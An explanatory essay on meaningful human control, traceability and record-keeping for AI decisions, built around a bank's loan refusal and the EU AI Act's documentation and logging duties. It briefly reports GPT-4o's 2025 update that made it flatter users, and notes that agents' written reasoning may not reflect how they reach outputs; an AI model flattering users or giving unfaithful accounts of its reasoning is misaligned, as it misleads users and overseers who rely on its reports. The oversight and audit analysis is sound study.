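Tracking can concern almost anyone's reasons, so a system may have to respond to reasons that conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio addressed this problem in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), using the example of cars that a person can either drive or hand over to software. They place reasons on a scale by their distance from the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to overtake now is a proximal reason. Her plan to be home by six is more distal, and a legislator's aim of keeping roads safe is more distal still.

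More direct control by the user can mean less meaningful control. If a driver switches off the software to speed through a residential street, the car follows her immediate intention more closely but is less responsive to the reasons behind the speed limit. Which change matters more is a moral question. For an automated car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would give priority to the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, and disregard a driver's personal interpretation of them.

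The reasons in the bank example fall on a similar scale. The officer's wish to finish sixty applications is the most proximal, the risk department's aim of reducing losses is more distant, and a legislature's aim of fair access to credit is the most distant. Changing the cut-off in March made the system follow the risk department's reasons almost immediately, but no one checked how the change affected fair access to credit.

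### Meeting one condition without the other

The Uber crash in Tempe was a tracking failure because the car's software did not respond properly to something every driver has reason to care about, a pedestrian away from a marked crossing. Designers can address such failures by improving the software or by changing the car's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

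In cars, tracing depends on whether people can do what designers expect of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want psychological evidence that drivers are able and motivated to take over when necessary, and then suitable training and licensing.

A medical decision aid can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose a hospital group uses software to decide which chest X-rays a radiologist should read first. Most of the severely ill patients in the training data came from one hospital, and the software has learned to recognise that hospital's scanner. A patient with pneumonia at another hospital gets a low priority whatever her lungs look like. The head of radiology is trained in the software and fully understands that she answers for missed cases. She also has test results for each hospital that would reveal the problem, but she hasn't compared them. The harm traces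 to her, although the software does not track the state of patients' lungs.

Software can also satisfy tracking but fail tracing. Suppose that better software responds correctly to signs of disease and follows the group's priorities at every hospital. Its engineers know its limits but assume that doctors will catch any errors. The doctors expect patients to hold them responsible, but nobody has trained them to use the software and they overestimate what it can do. No patient has come to harm yet, but if a hospital buys a new scanner that the software handles badly, nobody is well placed to foresee the problem.

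A doctor also needs a way to act on a disagreement. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say that if a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the system must allow a correction and the corrected result must take effect. Neither condition of meaningful human control states this directly. A hospital could satisfy both through its designers and managers while giving the treating doctor no power to change the result.

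### Four design properties

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to bring the theory closer to engineering in *Meaningful Human Control* (2023) by proposing four properties that a system of humans and software should have. They used automated vehicles and AI-based hiring as examples. In the bank's case, each property requires different evidence.

| Property | Evidence the bank could collect | What would remain uncertain |
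|---|---|---|
| An explicit description of the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and software that stays within those limits | A written limit, such as consumer loans up to €25,000 with no disputed debts, and records of any scores produced outside it | Whether the people who wrote the limit foresaw the situations that matter |
| Humans and software have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation | A test in which officers predict the model's recommendation for sample applications | Whether officers who predict well also know when the recommendation is wrong |
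| People's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Written powers to overrule, time per application and the number of recommendations overruled | Whether few overrulings reflect a good model or hurried officers |
| Explicit links between the software's actions and humans who are aware of their moral responsibility | Named people who approved the model version, the cut-off and the refusal | Whether those people believed that they would have to answer for the result |

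The bank would do worst on the third property. An officer who handles sixty applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including the time to write a justification for overruling the software. The officer has formal authority to overrule it but little ability to do so. An examiner could test this without relying on the bank's records by inserting applications with obvious errors and counting how many the officers catch.

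Awareness is much harder to check. A signature shows that someone approved a cut-off, but people sign things they have not thought about. An interviewer can ask whether they expected to answer for the consequences, but after a complaint they will have a stake in the answer. The four properties thus let an outsider test part of the theory, while part of it still depends on what people thought at the time.

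### Objections

Critics complain that "meaningful human control" is too vague to enforce. Liu and Xu report that the United States has made this criticism and that the concept has no universally accepted definition. Scott Robbins's *The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control* (2024) examines how differently writers have understood it. Supporters can reply that law often uses open terms, such as "reasonable care", which courts interpret case by case. Some ambiguity also made it easier to start talks with diplomats who would have rejected a precise rule.

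Neither reply helps a bank decide what to do. Jovana Davidovic's *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023) is more practical. It identifies five purposes for which people ask for human control and argues that each calls for different institutions. If the purpose is fewer wrong refusals, the bank may gain more from correcting its data than from adding a second officer. But giving the applicant someone to reason with requires a person who knows the case, however good the data is. The phrase "meaningful human control" is probably too vague for a statute on its own, but duties written for a stated purpose can be specific enough.

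Tracking assumes agreement on which reasons are relevant. The bank's shareholders, applicants and regulator could all accept the definition and still disagree about whether the scoring model meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede this, and say that deciding whose reasons count means choosing the norms a system should follow. They present meaningful human control as necessary for a good system, not as sufficient. Law can settle some of the disagreement, for instance by ruling out an applicant's ethnicity as a reason for refusal. The moral question is then decided by law, and the tracking condition adds a requirement for evidence that the system complies.

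Peter Asaro and others argue that control over a weapon requires a human decision close in time to each attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control without this if they follow NATO's targeting procedures and release a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to its effects in space or time, but they doubt that current procedures suffice. Before deploying such a weapon, a commander would have to judge its accuracy, its compliance with the law in that setting, the risk of enemy tampering and the training of its operators, among other things, and a rule requiring these judgments does not ensure that she can make them.

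Constraints set in advance suit the bank better than they appear to in this comparison. A rule that sends every application with an old unpaid bill to a specialist would work at any hour and would not depend on the officer's attention. If someone had thought of this rule, it would have caught this applicant's case. Constraints fail in situations nobody foresaw, but an officer with eight minutes and no way to know the bill was settled would have missed the error too. Neither arrangement gives the bank a way to hear from the applicant before the decision.

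Finally, control and responsibility do not always go together. In a well-known philosophical example, a captain tells a traveller named Jim that all the prisoners will die unless he chooses one to be shot. Jim controls who dies, but on one analysis responsibility for the death traces to the captain, who created the choice. Kiener's lorry driver, by contrast, could not have avoided the child, yet he owes the parents an account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, unlike some forms of liability.

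A bank can still owe an applicant reasons when its model fails both conditions for meaningful human control, just as it can when its records are missing. This weakens the claim that every kind of responsibility requires such control. The conditions affect the quality of the bank's answer more than whether it owes one.

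## Recording what the designers intended

To trace a refusal back to people, an investigator needs to know what those people were trying to achieve. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll takes tracing a system to mean establishing how it worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, so that someone can explain why it behaves as it does. Logs of individual decisions may show that the model produced a score of 583, but not whether anyone meant an old telephone bill to count against an applicant.

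### Requirements and tests in conventional software

Engineers had a method for recording intent long before machine learning. They write down a goal, derive requirements from it, and link each requirement to the part of the design that implements it and to a test that checks it. A named person then approves the result. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes a definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing".

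The vendor's limit on loan size is an easy case. The goal is to use the system only for consumer loans of up to €25,000, so the requirement is that it must not score larger applications. A programmer implements this in one line of code that compares the amount with 25,000. A tester enters €25,000 and expects a score, then €25,001 and expects an error message, and the head of product signs the test report. Anyone who later reads that line of code can follow the links back to the reason for it.

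*Traceability*, a set of lecture slides on software engineering, distinguishes verification, which checks whether the engineers did what they said they would do, from validation, which checks whether the result behaves as it should. The tester's two entries verify the €25,000 limit, but they cannot show that the figure was sensible.

Companies often let these links lapse. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on one large industrial system, suggests that teams stopped maintaining them after adopting leaner ways of working, and that staff relied on workarounds to understand the system. *Pre-Requirement Specification Traceability* reports that the link from a requirement back to the need behind it has been especially hard to maintain.

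### How a model learns a proxy

The engineers of a learned model choose its training data and an objective, which is a quantity for the training process to maximize or minimize. That process, rather than a person, produces the rule that turns forty items of data into a score.

The bank wants to lend to people who can repay. No database directly records who can, so the engineers need a label, a recorded outcome for the model to predict. They choose default within twelve months. This differs from the bank's goal because a roof loan may run for five years, and a borrower who stops paying in month fourteen still counts as a success. The records also cover only people who got a loan, so they don't show how refused applicants would have done.

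Suppose that 1,000 past borrowers had an unpaid telephone bill on file. Half of them really owed the money, and 80 of those 500 (16%) defaulted. The other 500 had settled the bill, but the credit bureau's file didn't show it. Only 20 of them (4%) defaulted, the same rate as among borrowers with no such entry. The model has no data that distinguishes the two groups, so it assigns everyone with the entry the combined default rate of 10%. That includes this applicant, who belongs to the group with a 4% risk. The entry has become a proxy, something the model uses in place of what the bank wants to know.

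The vendor's usual tests would miss the problem. On new data with the same mix of borrowers, the model would predict that 10% of this group will default, and about 10% would. It would also pass verification, because it does what the engineers specified. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the bureau's entries with the telephone companies' own records, and nobody is likely to do that without a written requirement that settled debts not count.

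Kroll (2018) gives a more obvious example in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*. A credit model could learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. Good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so he thinks a proper review should reject such a model. An unpaid bill is harder to catch because it looks like a good reason to refuse a loan.

Engineers who build the software cars use to detect their surroundings have had similar difficulties. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 19 people in that field, seven of whom raised traceability. When a system missed a performance target, it was hard to locate the cause among learned models and ordinary code. The study concludes that traceability links must also cover models and datasets.

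Such links preserve part of the chain, because although nobody chose the weight on an unpaid bill, someone decided to include the bureau's data and can say whether they checked it. Kroll lists further questions for a design record to cover: who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and whether the harmful outcome would have occurred under the alternatives too. If the vendor had tried a 24-month label and dropped it for lack of older loans, a note recording this would probably help a complaints board more than a list of the model's weights.

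### Intent and causation in court

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues that opaque models also undermine legal tests. Many rules in American law depend on what a person intended or could foresee. Courts establish this by questioning people, reading their emails and relying on assumptions about how people normally behave. An opaque model cannot give its reasons. Its makers may also be unable to predict what it will do, so its output is poor evidence of what they intended.

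Bathaee applies this to several kinds of legal test. Some require proof that a person meant to bring about a forbidden result, such as a manipulated market price. Others examine a person's reasons for acting. Claims under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection can require proof of discriminatory intent. He argues that such tests can rarely be met when the conduct comes from a black box, and that tests of causation that depend on what someone could foresee also fail.

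Suppose the vendor's model gave lower scores to one ethnic group because it used postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity, and nobody had intended this result. A claimant who had to prove intent would probably find no incriminating email.

Kroll replies that those who argue this way look for purpose in the mechanism, when only people have purposes. Whoever deployed the model decided that it was good enough for the job, and others can examine the reasons for that decision. He calls it malpractice to use inadequate technology. He also rejects the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, since doctors must meet a standard of care even though they cannot foresee everything.

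This reply works for rules about care. The vendor can answer for choosing the label, and the bank for buying a model that its staff cannot read. The reply does not work for rules that require proof of a forbidden purpose, because choosing a label carelessly is different from wanting to disadvantage a group. Records can still help a claimant under those rules. If a dated test report showed that the vendor knew about the lower scores before it sold the model, the claimant would have evidence of knowledge, even if it did not prove purpose.

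Bathaee's solution also depends on human choices. Where AI only assists a human decision, he thinks existing tests can still work to some extent. For an autonomous system, he would base liability on how transparent it was, what constraints people placed on it and how closely they monitored it.

Kroll is too optimistic in claiming that information about design decisions is always available, since he himself describes poorly documented development as remarkably common. Staff may also resist keeping records or falsify them. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people changing data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform,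 so the survey cannot establish how common these practices are across companies.

### What the AI Act makes providers write down

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use, by what the provider says in its instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and other statements. The engineers' private intentions do not matter. If the vendor limited the model to consumer loans in its manual but recommended it for mortgages in its brochure, the brochure would count too.

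The intended purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk, so a provider might be tempted to describe it narrowly. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid high-risk status merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, according to the law firm Freshfields. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* adds that the stated purpose must be consistent across all of the provider's materials.

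Article 11 requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current list. The list matches the older engineering chain fairly closely.

| Link | What Annex IV requires | What the vendor might write |
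|---|---|---|
| Goal | The intended purpose | Support for staff deciding on consumer loans of up to €25,000 |
| Requirement | What the system is designed to optimise for, and its expected output | Accurate prediction of default within twelve months, expressed as a score |
| Design choice | Key choices with their rationale and assumptions, trade-offs, and the origin, selection and labelling of data | Why it chose twelve months, and why it included credit bureau records |
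| Test | Test procedures, accuracy measures and potentially discriminatory impacts | Error rates for different groups of applicants |
| Approval | Test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed | The name of the manager who accepted the error rates |

Annex IV comes close to a legal duty to record intent, but the signatures it requires are for the test reports. Nobody has to sign for the choice of label, which may have affected the applicant more than any test. Article 17 partly compensates by requiring the provider to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff. Small and medium-sized providers may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

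The file also covers only the provider's choices, so the bank's decision to raise the cut-off would not appear in it.

Providers must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, regardless of when it makes a particular recommendation. If the vendor put its model on the market in January 2028 and the bank used it to refuse a loan in November 2037, an authority would have about two months to ask for the file before the vendor's duty to keep it ended. Authorities must treat what they receive as confidential, and these provisions give the applicant no right to see it. The duties for credit scoring do not begin until December 2027, so no authority can yet use them to demand the vendor's file.

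### When a deployer changes the purpose

A record of intent loses much of its value if the user puts the system to a different use. Article 25 deals with this by making a deployer the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

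Suppose the bank also has a marketing model that predicts which customers will respond to a loan advertisement. This model is not high-risk. If the bank started using the model's output to decide who was creditworthy, the bank would become the provider and have to produce the technical documentation itself.

The consequences are less clear if the bank uses the vendor's scoring model for a €40,000 loan. The model is already high-risk, so the rule about changing a system's purpose does not apply. The rule on substantial modification concerns changes to the system, and the bank may have changed nothing except the applications it enters. The bank would still breach its duty as a deployer to follow the instructions. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI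 Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original company stops being the provider of that particular system but must help its successor by supplying adequate documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. A company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the bank would have to explain the design of a marketing model without access to the people who designed it. The bank would still be legally responsible, but it might know little about the original designers' reasons.

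### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single intended purpose from which to derive requirements. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and so may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. If the bank told its officers to paste applications into a chatbot and ask whether to lend, it could become the provider of a credit-scoring system. The bank would know why it gave that instruction but very little about how the developer selected the training data.

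Records are also split between companies when one adapts another's general-purpose model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies such a model enough to count as its provider need only document the modification, including new data and methods. An investigator may therefore need files from the original developer, the company that adapted the model and the bank.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a way to connect such files. In its example, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later consider unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions the chatbot was using and who approved them, but this information is often scattered across software tools and emails. Existing summaries, known as model cards,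 describe a model only at one moment. The paper recommends a chronological record that reveals any tampering and links each technical change to a named owner, an approval and the uses it covers. The record would also include waivers, in which someone with authority allows an exception to a rule.

An approval is of little use if nobody can tell what it applied to. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools, data sources and settings as well as on the model. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models, and found none that by default recorded a digital fingerprint of this whole configuration, meaning a code calculated from the contents that changes whenever they do. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for running models and agents assigned version numbers, but people can reassign a label that points to a version. An approval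 of the "current" chatbot may therefore come to apply to a configuration that the approver never saw. Azarang studied only default records, so individual companies may keep better ones.

### Published behaviour specifications

Some developers publish descriptions of how their general-purpose models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out desired behaviours and the order of priority for conflicting instructions. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a set of principles it calls a constitution. These documents resemble lists of requirements but apply across many uses.

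Published specifications of intended behavior let outsiders distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter users more. This contradicted the company's Model Spec, and OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals. Without the specification, critics could only have guessed whether OpenAI had intended the change.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such documents. They broke specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used a language model to write 2,360 test prompts, 20 for each statement. Sixteen models from six companies answered the prompts, and other language models judged whether each answer complied with the relevant statement.

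In the main measure, a model from the same company judged each model's answers. Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored lower on some important statements, including one on regulated advice, which matters to a bank.

The researchers selected prompts to produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. The comparison with Google is also weak, because Google's statements came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, while the tested models belonged to the later Gemini family. The study used Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which the company has since replaced, and models that newer ones have overtaken.

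Some apparent failures came from the wording of the specifications. One OpenAI statement told models to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although doing so could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the statement's narrow wording at the expense of its purpose. The engineers who chose "default within twelve months" as a label had a similar problem, because a model can meet the written target without achieving the goal behind it.

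A bank that uses a chatbot to answer loan enquiries would still need its own specification, because the developer's document cannot cover why the bank wanted the chatbot or what it should tell applicants. The bank could require the chatbot to explain the terms of a loan but never to predict whether an application will succeed. Staff would need to decide in advance whether "applicants with unpaid bills are often refused" counts as a prediction. They could then test the rule with sample questions, and a named manager could approve the results for a particular configuration of the chatbot.

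## Recording how a decision was made

The vendor's technical documentation describes the model's design but contains nothing about any particular applicant. To reconstruct the refusal of one application, an investigator needs a log of what happened when the bank assessed it.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. In the current text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations that may make the system a risk or amount to a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

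The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, any input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

For all other high-risk systems, Article 12 lets the provider decide what to log. One credit-scoring vendor might record each applicant's data, score and model version. Another might record only the time of each score and any error messages, and argue that this is enough to monitor the system as a whole. An applicant could not use the second log to find out why the bank refused her. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 12 into questions for providers of recruitment systems, including how detailed the logs are,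 whether they record calls to outside models, and who may read them.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, looked for answers in the Commission's request to the standards bodies. On logging, the Commission asks only that the standard cover everything in Article 12. The law leaves the details to the standard, so neither the law nor the request supplies them. The draft logging standard may still do so, but Mahale had not read it.

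Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Employers usually have no such rules. An employer that rejected an applicant on 10 January 2028 and considered six months appropriate could delete the log on 10 July. The provider would still have to keep its technical documentation available for years.

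The words "under their control" also allow companies to divide the record. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it may hold the log of the score while the bank holds the log of the officer's click, and neither has to keep both logs. An authority can demand access to a provider's logs under Article 21, but they contain only what the provider chose to record.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Mahale points out that two related parts of the Act have applied since August 2026. One gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and the other requires providers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that investigators of such an incident need records of what happened and what state the system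 was in at the time, in a form that others can check. The Act therefore requires explanations and investigations sixteen months before it requires the logs they may depend on.

### A log entry for the loan refusal

Suppose the bank decides to record enough to reconstruct the whole refusal. For each field in the table below, the right-hand column lists a question that would be hard or impossible to answer if the bank left out only that field.

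| Field | Entry for this refusal | Question that loses its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | All forty items of data, including "telephone bill, €340, unpaid" | Which facts about her did the model use? |
| Data source | Application form; credit bureau file, retrieved on 12 November 2026 at 14:31 | Who supplied the wrong fact and can correct it? |
| Model version | 4.2 | Which model would the vendor have to rerun to check the score? |
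| Score | 583 | Did the officer's screen show the score that the model had calculated? |
| Threshold | 600, in force since March | Was 583 too low on that day? |
| Rule applied | Recommend refusal if the score is below the threshold | Did the score lead to the refusal, or did some other rule? |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, recommendation and summary of the application, but not the bureau's file | Could the officer have noticed the telephone bill? |
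| What the reviewer did | Confirmed after 40 seconds, with no comment | Did anyone examine the application before the bank refused it? |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:32:50 | Did the refusal come before or after a correction to her file? |
| Authority | Officer 217, who may overrule with a written justification; the head of risk approved the threshold | Who could have decided differently? |

Some fields are much more useful together. With both the input and the model version, the vendor could rerun the model to check that it produced 583, then change the telephone bill to "settled" and see whether the score reached 600. Without the input, neither test is possible. The bank could ask the credit bureau for the file again, but the bureau might have corrected it since.

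The threshold is easy to leave out of the record because the bank can always look up the current one. But if the bank lowered it back to 580 next spring, an investigator who found a score of 583 and a refusal might conclude that the officer had made a mistake.

The two fields about the reviewer come from the bank's own software, so the vendor's model cannot supply them. Without them, a careful officer's confirmation looks the same in the log as a hurried one's. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to show that effective human oversight was possible. An entry such as "Officer 217: confirmed" shows little about oversight unless the bank can link it to what was on the screen and what the officer had the power to do.

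### Detecting changes to a log

The bank writes and stores its own log, so an employee might be tempted to alter it after a complaint. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the AI Act as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 contain no such wording.

A common way to reveal changes is a hash chain. A hash function turns text of any length into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, which normally changes whenever the text does. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

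h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || means writing one thing directly after another. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

In a toy version, each entry is just an applicant's score, h_0 is 10, and H gives the remainder after division by 97. Three applicants score 640, 583 and 702, and someone later changes the second score to 603.

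| Entry | Original calculation | Calculation after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10640 gives 67 | 10640 gives 67 |
| 2 | 67583 gives 71 | 67603 gives 91 |
| 3 | 71702 gives 19 | 91702 gives 37 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that entry 2 now gives a hash of 91, while the log still contains 71. If the culprit replaces 71 with 91, entry 3 will no longer match its stored hash of 19, even though the third score hasn't changed. Every later entry has the same problem.

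This toy function is easy to cheat, because adding 97 to a score doesn't change the remainder. A score of 680 would also give 71. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find another entry that gives the same result.

Someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To guard against this, the bank could send its latest hash to its supervisor every evening. A rewritten log would produce a different hash from the one the supervisor held. The supervisor's copy would also show whether someone had deleted the newest entries, since deleting them leaves a shorter but valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recalculate a chain to confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but for the newest entries this works only if someone else holds a later hash.

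A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the bank wrote it, so a false entry such as "Telephone bill, €340, unpaid" would pass every check. It also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If staff had handled some applications in a spreadsheet, the chain would have no gap. To find the missing cases, an auditor would need a separate count, such as the number of refusal letters the bank had sent.

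Entries written by people can also become less informative over time. Solozobov concedes that even compulsory fields will gradually stop matching what staff do. For instance, officers who have to justify every overruling might start pasting in the same sentence.

### Log formats proposed in 2026

Solozobov's paper proposes the Decision Event Schema, a template for recording each decision in a single entry. A survey of more than 25 existing formats found none that combined what a model calculated, which rules the software applied, how systems passed information to one another, and governance details such as human overrides. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against written rules. It records a rule's input, result and version, but nothing about a model or a human override. The survey included only formats with published field definitions,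 so some banks may have more complete formats of their own.

The schema has ten required fields. For the loan refusal, they would contain the schema's version, a unique identifier, the type of decision, the kind of logic behind it, the result, whether a person overrode the system, the time, a sequence number, the hashes and the entry's level of detail. They would not include the applicant's data, the score, the threshold or the officer's identity. Solozobov considers such an entry sufficient for Article 12's basic recording duty, but recommends that high-risk systems use at least a middle level of detail, which adds the inputs.

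In this case, the officer's confirmation needs investigating, but the schema is better suited to recording disagreement than agreement. If the officer had overruled the model, the bank would have had to record who did so and why. For a confirmation, the bank does not have to identify the officer unless it logs the click as a separate human decision. The schema also has no dedicated field for what the officer saw.

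Solozobov uses published speed measurements to estimate how much the schema's longer entries would slow down each of five methods of protecting logs, but has not tested the schema on live decisions.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small software library to show that their audit trail for language models is practical. It records events during training and use, lets staff enter approvals and exceptions in the same log, and checks the hash chain. They demonstrated it with example components, not in a working bank or hospital. For a chatbot, the library stores hashes of questions and answers, with an optional short preview, so an investigator who needed the exact wording of bad advice would have to find it in another log. The researchers also acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

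### Records of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages or using other software. Suppose the bank used an agent that retrieved the credit bureau's file, asked another company to verify the applicant's income, called the vendor's model and drafted the refusal letter. Four organisations might then each log part of the decision.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that no single log captures the complete decision in such systems. It suggests a protocol for sharing traces between agents, but leaves the formal specification to future work. As a simpler first step, every organisation could attach the same identifier to its entries for a given application. Ojewale and colleagues add that a company could publish a signed reference to its own entry, along with hashes, so that others could verify the connection without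 seeing trade secrets. Either method requires the organisations to cooperate, so the bank cannot create a complete record alone.

Even a complete record may not show which step caused the outcome. One way to find out is to repeat the run with one step changed, but this can mislead, as Mahale shows with an artificial chain of four steps. The second step retrieves a value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fourth step copies that value nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values, and the first and third steps don't affect it. In the recorded run, both values were 1, so the outcome was 1.

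If an investigator changes the first step and reruns everything after it, the retrieved value is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the outcome averages 0.5 over many runs. Changing the second step, the retrieval, also gives an average of 0.5. The first step therefore seems to matter as much as the retrieval, even though it is useless.

The investigator can avoid this mistake by reusing the original random numbers for the later steps. Changing the first step then leaves the outcome at 1, while changing the second still lowers the average to 0.5. The investigator can do this only if the log contains the random numbers or a way to regenerate them.

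The improved method can also mislead. In about one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the value. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the second step retrieves, so the retrieval seems to have no effect.

Mahale derives twelve requirements for the records that such tests need. The records must include the order of the steps, each step's input and output, the source of randomness, the exact software and hardware, and the state of any outside database at the time. Most existing tools record enough to reconstruct the order of the steps, but exact replay is much harder. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and still produced 80 different answers.

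Mahale has tested these methods only on artificial data. A planned experiment on a real decision system did not take place because no suitable system was available, and no provider has tried to meet the twelve requirements. The requirements may therefore be harder to meet, or less useful, than they appear.

Developers already keep detailed traces of what agents do, but mainly to find faults. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these 63 documents, 37 clearly showed traces or monitoring. Only six clearly placed a check before a consequential action, and two described a way to undo or repair such an action. One gave people a clear way to challenge an action, but it concerned AI design in general rather than a particular agent.

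They conclude that traces serve mainly for debugging and only secondarily for answerability. For example, an AI booking agent's log may record a purchase even though the traveller never saw the final fare or cancellation terms. Someone affected by an agent's action may not know that an agent was involved, and so may not know which record to ask for.

The study gives better evidence about what outsiders can find out than about what companies do, and its figures do not measure how agents work in practice. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, and a complaints procedure would seldom belong in a research paper about an agent's abilities. One researcher did the main classification, and the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail.

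AI companies, researchers and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log the agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans. Written reasoning, however, may not reflect how a model reached its output. Developers should also let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

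In the loan case, the bank would be both the user and the coordinator. It would have to combine the four organisations' records and could inspect the result, but the principle alone would not give the applicant access to it.

### Storage, privacy and surveillance

Storage is a minor cost for a lending bank. Solozobov estimates that a full entry takes up 5 to 20 kilobytes. If 50 officers each handled 60 applications a day for 250 days a year, their entries would take up at most 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

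A faster system, such as a payment network that checks 10,000 transactions a second, would produce about 17 terabytes of full entries a day. Solozobov therefore suggests full entries for risky or unusual decisions and short ones, of 200 to 500 bytes, for routine cases. But an error such as the wrong telephone bill can look routine until someone complains, and by then it is too late to record more.

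The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. A full entry contains forty facts about the applicant, and an agent could copy them into several companies' logs. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) accordingly includes deletion policies in its record-keeping requirements.

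Deleting an entry would break a hash chain, so the bank can store the applicant's data separately and put only its hash in the log, as Solozobov recommends for personal data. The chain remains valid when the bank deletes the data, but nobody can rerun the model on it any more. If the data has only a few possible values, such as "paid" and "unpaid", anyone could hash each one and see which matches the log. To prevent this, the bank would have to add a secret random value before hashing.

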